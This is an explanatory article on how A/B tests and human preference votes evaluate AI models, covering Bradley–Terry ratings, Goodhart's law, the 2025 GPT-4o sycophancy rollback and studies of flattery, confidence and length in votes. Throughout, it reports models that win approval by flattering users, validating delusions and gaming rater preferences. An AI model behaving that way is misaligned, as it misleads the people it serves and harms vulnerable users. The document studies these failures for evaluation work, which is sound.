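# A/B tests of AI models: telling real improvement from answers that merely win over human raters

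## What does an A/B test of two AI models measure?

An A/B test is an experiment that assigns users or prompts at random to two versions of a product, called variants, and compares the outcomes. Web companies adopted the method to choose between page designs and search algorithms, and AI companies now use it to choose between versions of a chatbot, a coding assistant or a tutor. The outcome is usually a measure of human approval, such as a vote or a click on a thumbs-up button. The target quality is what the developer wants to improve, such as the correctness of the answers or their lasting usefulness to the user. Developers measure approval because it often rises with target quality, but people also approve of answers that flatter them or look well organised, whatever the content.

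### Two ways to run the comparison

One design gives each user a single variant. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft used this design on its websites. Software splits the users at random, each user keeps the same variant on every visit, and the team compares the groups on an agreed measure, called the overall evaluation criterion. Microsoft tests AI models the same way. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports experiments on a model that suggests edits to programmers while they type. The team drew a small fraction of eligible users at random, divided them equally between the old system and the new one, and compared the groups over five to fourteen days.

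Some developers assign conversations, rather than people, to each version. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes live experiments on Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, most of which assign each conversation thread separately. This gives the team more independent observations from the same number of pupils. But one pupil may get version A one day and version B the next, so if that pupil comes back the following week, the team can't clearly attribute the return to either version.

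The other common design is the side-by-side comparison, in which one person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better. This person, called a rater, may be a paid annotator, an expert or an ordinary user. Public voting sites, or arenas, use this design. On the best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a visitor types a prompt and receives two answers labelled "Model A" and "Model B", as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The visitor may continue the conversation, then votes for one of the models, declares a tie or rejects both answers as bad. The site picks the two models and shows their names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking. Companies also test unreleased models there under codenames.

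The usual metrics depend on the test's design. A side-by-side comparison yields a win rate, the share of comparisons that a variant wins. When each user has only one variant, the developer has to rely on ratings of single answers or on users' behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tries a candidate model for ChatGPT on a small number of users and looks at thumbs up and thumbs down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The Copilot team counts the suggestions that each programmer accepts, and the accepted characters that remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes. It also records the share of users who accept a suggestion on at least two different days, to measure whether people return. A gain on one metric can hide a loss on another. For example, a model that shows more suggestions may get more of them accepted but also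 interrupt the programmer more often. The team therefore sets guardrails, which are metrics that must not get significantly worse while the main one improves.

### Turning votes into ratings

A win rate describes one pair of variants. To rank many models on one list, arenas use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise wins and losses into one rating per model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the basic formula. Each model has a hidden positive strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

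P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B and 75% of its votes against a third model, C. Strengths of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly, because 3/(3 + 2) is 0.60 and 3/(3 + 1) is 0.75. The formula then predicts that B will win 2/(2 + 1), or about 67%, of its votes against C, even if nobody has compared the two. Strengths of 30, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions, because only the ratios matter.

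Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the strength. If s and t are the logarithms for A and B, the same formula becomes P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(t − s)), so the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Leaderboards convert these scores to a more familiar scale. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) uses one for Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. On that scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a gap of 100 points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a win rate of 64%.

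The formula has no term for correctness. A model's strength is the number that best accounts for the votes, so it reflects every reason people had for voting as they did. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore treat arena rankings as measures of human preference, not as direct measures of accuracy or technical capability. Analysts can adjust the ratings for features of presentation, such as length or bold text, by measuring them and adding them to the formula. This is called style control.

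### Training on ratings, and Goodhart's law

Developers use human ratings to train models as well as to judge finished ones. In Lambert's description, the developer has the model write two answers to a prompt and asks a person which is better. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which stands in for the raters. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores, put through the Bradley–Terry formula, make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Raters only compare the two answers they are shown, and both may be wrong.

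Goodhart's law describes the risk in this arrangement. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them to control an outcome. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of decision-making agents, lists four ways this can happen. The measure may be an imperfect guide to the goal from the start, as height is for picking basketball players. Hard optimisation may reach a range where the measure and the goal are no longer correlated. The measure may share a cause with the goal without contributing to it, or an agent may manipulate the measure on purpose. The shared-cause mechanism applies directly to chatbots, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with length. If informative answers tend to be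 long, a reward model may come to score length itself, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimising the measure does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. Lambert says the harmful form is familiar in training on ratings, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers peaks and then declines. An A/B test that counts the same kind of approval may miss the decline, because training has already fitted the variant to the tastes of people like those voting in the test.

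### What random assignment settles

Confounding, in the strict sense, occurs when something influences both which variant people receive and how they respond. *Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, 2016) gives the example of software users who see more error messages but are less likely to abandon the product, because heavy users run into more errors and are also more likely to stay. An AI company would have the same problem if it let customers switch to a new model whenever they liked and then compared satisfaction, because enthusiasts would switch first.

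Random assignment removes this problem. Kohavi notes that when both variants run at the same time on randomly divided users, only the difference between the variants or chance can explain a change in the metrics, and a significance test deals with chance. This protection fails if the split was not random, so engineers check it. Kohavi cites a test meant to have equal groups that ended with 821,588 users in one and 815,482 in the other. A fair split would produce even this small a gap less than once in 500,000 tries, so the advice is to stop analysing the result and look for the fault.

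In a side-by-side comparison, the same person judges both answers to the same prompt, which is a further safeguard against confounding. Confounding can still return when an analyst asks which kinds of answer people like. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that raters often write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and may well prefer the jargon, so their votes would suggest that people in general like it. Some arena votes also compare models that were not randomly assigned. On Compar:IA, 19% of the decisive votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed came from a mode in which users choose the two models themselves.

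If the assignment is sound and variant B wins, something about B caused the win. But B differs from A in content, style, speed and tone all at once, and the test can't separate their effects. Fresh and Shin (2026) discuss the same problem in political science in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* Their main example is a study that assigns some people to a civil chatbot and others to a rude one, then asks about their trust in democratic institutions. The civil chatbot may also seem more expert, and people may talk to it for longer, so the experiment identifies the effect of using one chatbot instead of the other, not the effect of civility.

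Fresh and Shin treat this as a problem of interpretation, in which a researcher correctly estimates the effect of the whole system but mistakenly credits it to one property. The estimate itself becomes biased when the researcher then compares outcomes by a feature of the messages, because the comparison also picks up everything that tends to accompany that feature. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) traces the problem to the fact that experimenters can usually randomise whole texts but cannot directly manipulate the features inside them.

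The history of scurvy shows how misreading an experiment can do harm. In the eighteenth century the physician James Lind gave pairs of sailors different treatments, and the two who received oranges and lemons recovered. As Kohavi tells it, Lind did not understand why, and later treated patients with lemon juice concentrated by heating, which destroys vitamin C. Kohavi concludes that "controlled experiments tell you which variant won, not why."

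An A/B test of an AI product measures more than the model. Each Copilot experiment tests a model together with the settings of the editor that displays its suggestions. Without changing the model, the team got users to dismiss 22.40% fewer suggestions by stopping ignored ones from reappearing. If the same release had included a new model, an observer could easily have credited the model for the drop. Lambert remarks that even speed can matter, because users may think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

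A third problem is that the metric may not measure the intended quality. Kohavi and colleagues report that a bug in one experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. The random split worked and everyone knew that the bug was the cause, but both metrics rose because the product had become worse. Kohavi and colleagues recommend sessions per user as the key metric instead, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

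Of these three problems, only biased assignment is confounding in the strict sense, and only the Bing case is purely a failure of the metric. Bundling would do little harm if the metric were right, because a developer who could measure lasting usefulness directly would have no urgent need to know which property of the variant produced it. When the metric is approval, it matters a great deal which properties are bundled together, because some of them raise approval without changing target quality.

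### A valid test with a false conclusion

An A/B test can mislead even a careful developer who wants more correct answers. In an invented example, variants A and B are equally correct on every prompt, but B bolds key phrases and adds headings, which raises its odds of winning a vote by 20%. The odds would otherwise be even, so they become 1.2 to 1, and B wins 1.2/2.2, or 54.5%, of the votes.

An effect of that size is plausible. Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed 137,113 French votes and found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for the models and the other formatting features. Also adjusting for length and language reduced the figure to 11%. These are associations, so they don't show that the bold text caused the votes.

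If 10,000 people voted and the variants were truly tied, the standard error of the win rate would be the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000, or 0.005, which is half a percentage point. B's lead over a tie is 4.5 points, about nine standard errors, which is too large to reasonably attribute to chance. B would score about 32 points higher than A on the arena scale.

The developer has made no statistical error. The assignment was random, the sample was large, and B would very probably win again if the developer repeated the test. People do choose B more often, but B is not the better model if "better" means more correct. More votes would only measure the same preference more precisely. With 40,000 votes, the lead would be about eighteen standard errors, and the two variants would still be equally correct.

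The error is more serious if A is the better variant. Suppose A's more accurate answers raise its odds by 10%, and the two effects multiply, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model with added features. B's odds are then 1.2/1.1, or about 1.09 to 1, and B still takes 52.2% of the votes, more than four standard errors above a tie. The developer would release the less accurate model on what looks like strong evidence.

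### Rater exploits and the choice of target

A rater exploit is a gain in approval caused by something that does not raise target quality, such as B's extra 4.5 points in the first version of the example. It can arise without anyone intending it, because training on ratings strengthens whatever raters reward, even if nobody has noticed what that is. The same model can also have real improvements, since one variant can gain some votes by being more accurate and others by looking tidier. Rater exploits are not limited to visual features. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days. The update had done well in A/B tests but was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or praise users regardless of merit.

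The definition depends on the developer's target, which makes some cases hard. If the target is that people complete a task, a numbered list can raise target quality, because someone resetting a router may find a step in the list that they would miss in a dense paragraph. Formatting a one-line fact as a list adds nothing. A kind tone may keep a discouraged pupil working, but when someone asks whether a business plan is sound, warmth that softens the bad news works against the purpose of the question.

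Lambert argues that style matters because it is part of how people take in information, and that a model that is more enjoyable to use is more valuable even if its knowledge has not improved. Lambert also grants that developers have often overdone it, with training that raised scores on chat leaderboards but damaged performance in mathematics or coding. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that a longer answer may be more complete, so adjusting for length can remove real differences in quality along with bias.

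The same vote count can therefore support opposite verdicts, depending on the target. B's win is good evidence of success if the developer in the example wanted to make answers more pleasant to read, but not if the goal was correctness. A sceptic can also misuse the choice of target, by picking one so narrow that every improvement in presentation counts as an exploit. To limit such disputes, the Copilot team specifies its target metrics before each experiment, based on what the change should achieve. A chatbot developer can do the same by writing down what the new variant should do better before anyone votes, because it is easy to find a target that suits the winner afterwards.

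## How did a ChatGPT update win its A/B test and still fail?

OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, and newspapers later added details from inside the company.

### The update and its tests

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI explains that for each update, staff try many small changes to the training separately, combine them into one model and evaluate that model for launch. The model first learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. It then goes through reinforcement learning, the score-driven training that Lambert describes, but with several reward signals instead of one. These signals reflect correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

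The April update changed how the model used fresher data, user feedback and memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations). It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The company then ran offline evaluations on the combined model, using fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results were generally good. Poor results on safety evaluations could block a launch, but these evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style. Finally, the company ran an A/B test on a small number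 of users, who seemed to like the new model.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few testers had doubts they couldn't quantify. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reported that free users got it first and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

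### The version called HH

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a later New York Times investigation into how OpenAI made the decision. According to the newspaper, a version known internally as HH became the favourite in A/B tests because users returned to it more often. Daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for the chatbot's tone, found that HH mostly agreed with users to keep the conversation going, and advised against releasing it. Management put engagement first and approved the release anyway.

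The Decoder's summary names no employee as the source of these details. OpenAI's own account doesn't mention HH, and lists only "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests record. In both accounts, users liked the model, some staff had doubts, and the company overruled them. But OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, while the Times reports that a whole team did. If OpenAI is right, the main failure was one of measurement, but if the Times is right, the company had identified the fault and released the model anyway.

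After the Bing bug, Kohavi and colleagues advised counting sessions per user because satisfied people come back. The report about return visits also complicates that advice, since HH apparently did well on a similar metric. People return to a search engine largely because it finds what they want. They may return to a chatbot for that reason too, but also for company or reassurance, so flattery can raise return visits without making the answers more useful.

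OpenAI may have relied on user preferences before the April update. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, excerpted on a reader's website, attributes GPT-4o's popularity largely to training on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Unnamed people involved in the training said the company called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing users' choices could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them because GPT-4o was successful with users. If this is accurate, OpenAI had already seen approval rise without a matching rise in capability.

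### What the tests did not measure

OpenAI had no launch test that tracked sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the launch process.

The A/B test could not fill that gap, because it mostly measured approval. It was also not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and then counted the same kind of click in the test. A held-out measure is one that the developer does not use to train or select the variant, but keeps to check whether a gain is real. Thumbs feedback was no longer held out, so a good score on it was weak evidence that the model had improved in any other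 respect.

The metrics may also have covered too short a period. In its first statement on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy praise for a business plan today and regret trusting it after spending their savings, but a click at the end of the conversation records only the enjoyment. OpenAI gives no duration, sample size or win rate for the test, so outsiders can't judge how much of the later effect the test could have detected.

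Averages also hide rare harms. Suppose a new version seriously misleads one user in a thousand and pleases the others slightly more. Even if every misled user clicks thumbs-down, and some may click thumbs-up instead, the approval rate drops by at most 0.1 percentage points, which a one-point gain among everyone else would conceal. By March 2025, according to the Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was receiving emails about conversations in which people felt understood as never before. In some of these, the chatbot was confirming delusions. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases illustrate a kind of harm that an average approval score is badly suited to detect, though they are not specific to the April update, and the count can't establish how many of the crises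 ChatGPT caused.

An A/B test compares a new version only with the old one, and the old one may share the fault. Users were already complaining before the April release. *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025), published two days before that release began, described the sycophancy of an update from 27 March. The Times reported that OpenAI later went back to the March version, which had sycophancy problems of its own. OpenAI called the restored version "more balanced". Both accounts can be true, since the March version may have flattered users less than the April one but still too much.

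### What the case leaves open

OpenAI reported that the A/B test was positive and that the model had a serious fault, and it had little reason to invent either. The cause of the fault is much less certain.

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to produce the sycophancy. The company believes they jointly weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made the problem worse in some conversations, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

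An invented example shows how such a combination could work. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If thumbs feedback has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering answer's is 0.7 + 0.2w. The totals are equal when w is 0.2, so training favours the candid answer below that weight and the flattering answer above it. Now suppose a developer tries two new signals, each with a weight of 0.12 and the same scores as thumbs feedback. Either signal alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but together they have a weight of 0.24 and the flattering answer wins, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

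Other causes are possible. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, noted that OpenAI had changed the system prompt as well as the model. Research on open models, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training, suggests that stages before reinforcement learning may also contribute. *Don't Blame The Preferences*, a 2026 paper, measured sycophancy at each stage in several model families. On a test of social sycophancy, which includes excessive validation, supervised fine-tuning generally raised scores more than any other stage. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. Even the base models, which had not yet been fine-tuned, deferred to claims in the prompt. The base models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every later version did.

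These papers make it harder to assume that the thumbs signal alone was responsible, since each ChatGPT update involves new training on top of the base model. But they study how sycophancy develops in open models, so they don't explain why one release of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the one before. To find out, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and test each version for sycophancy. OpenAI reports no such comparison in either statement.

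It is also uncertain whether sycophancy won the A/B test. Users may have preferred the update for its better memory or fresher data, and put up with the flattery or failed to notice it. The Times's account of HH makes it more likely that flattery won users over, but a comparison of two complete models can't separate these explanations.

The case is also a poor guide to how often expert testers' doubts turn out to be right. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Testers may have had misgivings about some that caused no trouble, but people remember the warning about the April update because that update failed.

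### What OpenAI promised and what it did

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, including personality, based on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." In its first statement, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight but didn't explain how it would measure it.

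The clearest evidence of a change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the model's safety testing. It then tested the models on fixed prompts that could elicit a bad response. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The fast version of GPT-5 that replaced it scored 0.052, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040.

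The company also measured sycophancy on live traffic in early A/B tests. In a random sample of responses, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. Unlike the April experiment, which recorded how much users liked the model, these tests also recorded a fault that users might like.

Both results have limits. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score, so a test that uses similar scoring is not a held-out measure. The live figures are stronger evidence because the prompts came from ordinary use, but the company does not explain who or what judged the responses. It also gives no absolute rates, so a 75% fall could mean a drop from 20% of responses to 5%, or from 2% to 0.5%. OpenAI has published absolute estimates for other faults. For the later GPT-5.4 Thinking, it used conversations with an earlier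 model to estimate that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate its harassment policy.

GPT-5 still had problems that its launch results could not reveal, because the launch tests did not cover them. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced tests for unhealthy emotional reliance and for responses to signs of delusion or mania. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that only 50.7% of responses from the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model passed the first test, and 27.3% passed the second. An updated model from 3 October scored 97.6% and 92.6%. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores are a poor guide to ordinary conversations, and part of the gain may be specific to such cases.

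According to the Times, the less sycophantic GPT-5 was not connecting with users emotionally, and in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure. The company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI brought back a warmer tone that month. Fortune (2026) reported that it also took account of people who missed GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users choose a friendlier style. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite petitions to keep it (Quartz, 2026).

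This suggests that a developer who removes flattery may lose some approval and usage, and will then be under pressure to win them back. It doesn't mean that OpenAI reintroduced sycophancy, because a model can be warm and still tell people they are wrong.

OpenAI's launch documents from 2026 give less detail on sycophancy. In May, an OpenAI research lead announced that a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant was less sycophantic, but Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* gives no figure. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) stated that the model corrects users when agreement would not be useful, but it included no measurement. The system card for that release has no section on sycophancy.

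Outsiders can't easily check the promise to block launches, because a cancelled release may leave no public trace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block even internal use of a model, but the company introduced them alongside security measures for a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

The August 2026 release is a closer parallel to the GPT-4o case, because two kinds of evidence conflicted again. The release's system card, *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), reports results from simulated conversations designed to provoke bad responses about self-harm. The share of responses that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Experiments on live users showed no such increase. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the discrepancy.

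This time the live experiments tracked harmful responses as well as approval, so they are better evidence than the April 2025 A/B test. But conversations as difficult as the simulated ones are probably rare in ordinary use, and the company doesn't state how many the experiments included. If a live test includes too few, it could miss even a threefold increase.

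## Which features win votes without improving the answer?

Researchers suspect that five features win votes on their own: sycophancy, unfounded confidence, length, warmth and speed. To show that one of them is a rater exploit, they need evidence that it wins approval without raising target quality. Some studies are observational and look for what winning answers in existing votes have in common, but randomised experiments give better evidence of cause.

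### The HUMAINE study

*The State of HUMAINE* covers several of these features in one set of votes. It reports on HUMAINE, a continuing study of how people experience AI, run by Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for research. Each participant talks to two anonymous models about a subject of their choice, compares them on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics, and then picks an overall winner or calls a tie. The data up to June 2026 cover 51 models, 23,707 people in Britain and the United States, and 50,769 decisive votes.

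AI judges scored the conversations on 14 features, including substance (how far the model achieved the user's goal), sycophancy and verbosity. Using the scores for 49,383 votes, Prolific calculated how strongly each feature was associated with winning.

It reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1. Here, an odds ratio is the factor by which those odds change when the difference between the two models' scores on a feature increases by one standard deviation, a gap of typical size. If two models would otherwise split the votes evenly, an odds ratio of 1.33 gives the higher-scoring one odds of 1.33 to 1, or 57% of the votes. A ratio of 1 means the feature has no association with winning, and a ratio below 1 means it is associated with losing.

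| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Implied win rate | Within-model odds ratio | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 59.8% | 1.28 | 56.1% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 57.1% | 1.12 | 52.8% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 48.5% | 0.96 | 49.0% |

The pooled figures don't adjust for differences between models, so they overstate the effect of praise if models that win for other reasons, such as better knowledge, also praise users more. The within-model figures adjust for this by giving each model a Bradley–Terry strength. They show whether a model does better than its strength would predict when it is more sycophantic than usual. The adjustment reduces the sycophancy effect from 0.29 to 0.11 on the logarithmic scale, or by about 60%.

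Prolific attributes the difference to "weak models that happen to be sycophantic". That explanation seems backwards, because weak models lose often, so their sycophancy would lower the pooled figure. Sycophancy would inflate the pooled figure only if the more sycophantic models won more on balance. The 60% of the effect that disappears after the adjustment may not all be spurious, either. If a model flatters in nearly every conversation and wins votes by doing so, the adjustment counts those votes as part of the model's strength. The within-model figure may therefore understate the effect of sycophancy, while the pooled figure may overstate it.

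Prolific also counted "taste wins", in which the more effective answer wins without being longer or more flattering, and "cheap wins", in which the less effective answer wins while being more verbose or flattering. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1 (95% confidence interval 2.39 to 2.60), but the gap between them narrowed from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026. Prolific attributes this to models becoming more alike in substance, which leaves more close contests to be decided by surface features.

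These results depend on the AI judges. If the judges also mistake a confident tone for a job well done, they will record some undeserved wins as taste wins. An answer can also be wrong even if a judge scores it as achieving the user's goal. Outsiders can't rescore the conversations because Prolific keeps them private to stop developers from training on them. Prolific also sells access to human raters, so it has a commercial interest in finding that ordinary people judge well.

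### Rankings and training

Prolific made a second ranking with the estimated effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence removed. Its correlation with the ordinary ranking is 0.99, where 1 would mean the same order, but a few models still moved several places. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from ninth to sixth.

A feature such as flattery can mislead training even if it barely changes a ranking of models. Ranked models differ widely in strength, so a small bonus for flattery rarely changes their order, and if every model became more flattering by the same amount, the order would not change at all. Training compares answers that one model might give to the same prompt. These may be almost equal in substance, so a small bonus can decide which one training reinforces, and this repeats across thousands of prompts.

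In the pooled odds ratios, one standard deviation of sycophancy has roughly the same effect on votes as 0.7 standard deviations of substance. A reward model that learned this pattern would give the higher score to an answer that was one standard deviation more sycophantic, even if it were clearly worse in substance, as long as the gap was less than 0.7 standard deviations. With the within-model figures, the limit is just under half a standard deviation. The within-model figures are more relevant when one model wrote both answers, but the pooled figures are the better guide when the training votes compare different models, because a reward model receives only the text and can't adjust for the strength of the model that wrote it.

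Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested how training on ratings changes a model. They went back to 530 people in 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier, and used the old ratings to train a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in two ways. One version was trained on everybody's pooled ratings, and the other also learned settings for each individual. Participants then compared these two versions, the original model and a model given a written description of the user, without knowing which was which. After one answer from each, people chose the personalised version in 31.8% of trials, the pooled version in 28.5%, the original in 22.0% and the model with the description in 17.7%.

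This is experimental evidence that the training raised approval. The training also made the models 0.50 points more sycophantic, 0.46 points more specific and 0.63 points more relationship-seeking, meaning that they acted more like a friend than a tool, on ten-point scales scored by an AI judge. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even after an adjustment for length. Each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale, compared with 2.25 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. These links between traits and ratings are observational, but they suggest that the same training produced both a real improvement, more specific answers, and a change that probably won higher ratings without improving the answers.

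### Sycophancy

The claim that human ratings reward sycophancy goes back to Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023). The researchers found sycophancy in five leading assistants across four kinds of writing task. To find out why, they examined existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. People and reward models also chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one in a non-negligible share of cases. The finding about matching views was observational, but later experiments support it.

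In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict in which readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

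A sycophantic model may also sound kinder, so people may be rewarding its tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, reduced this problem by giving three AI systems the same instructions on tone and format. The systems differed only in whether they affirmed the user's views, stayed neutral or challenged them. After 500 people had a short conversation with each, in random order and without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

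In another of their experiments, 391 people rated either the sycophantic or the neutral system. The sycophantic one scored higher for emotional support and validation, but not significantly higher for practical advice and new perspectives. It may therefore be better at comforting people, but if the goal is good advice, this looks very much like exploiting raters.

More sycophancy does not always bring more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used instructions to create four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one that put accuracy before agreement, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic. Each of 200 people was randomly assigned one version to discuss policy questions with. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the default, but neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than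 the default on satisfaction, respect or trust.

The default version may already get most of the approval that agreement can bring. In a separate test, a user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. The discussion study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a small gain from extra sycophancy. Naveed and Fain also didn't vary tone separately from agreement, so the accuracy-first version may have lost approval because it sounded blunt. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

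### Unfounded confidence

The evidence on confidence is weaker because it comes from observational studies. In HUMAINE, answers that expressed an appropriate degree of certainty were slightly less likely to win than overconfident ones. The odds ratio for better calibration was 0.91, equivalent to a win rate of 47.6% between otherwise evenly matched answers.

In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) found a similar pattern in Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. Voters disliked tentative answers, which an AI model identified by phrases such as "This might help". Voters are sometimes right to mark these answers down, because hedging about a well-established fact makes an answer less useful. Prolific's measure is more relevant here because it concerns unjustified confidence, but an AI judge decided what confidence was justified.

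Boldness may do little to win votes. Kirk and colleagues scored how far each model committed to clear positions and found no association between those scores and people's ratings. Their training even made the models slightly less opinionated. To test this directly, researchers could show people the same claims, including some known to be false, with different degrees of stated certainty.

### Length

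Studies disagree most about the effect of length. In HUMAINE, wordier models did slightly worse. But in PRISM-X, each additional 100 characters in the first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, and votes on Compar:IA also favour longer answers.

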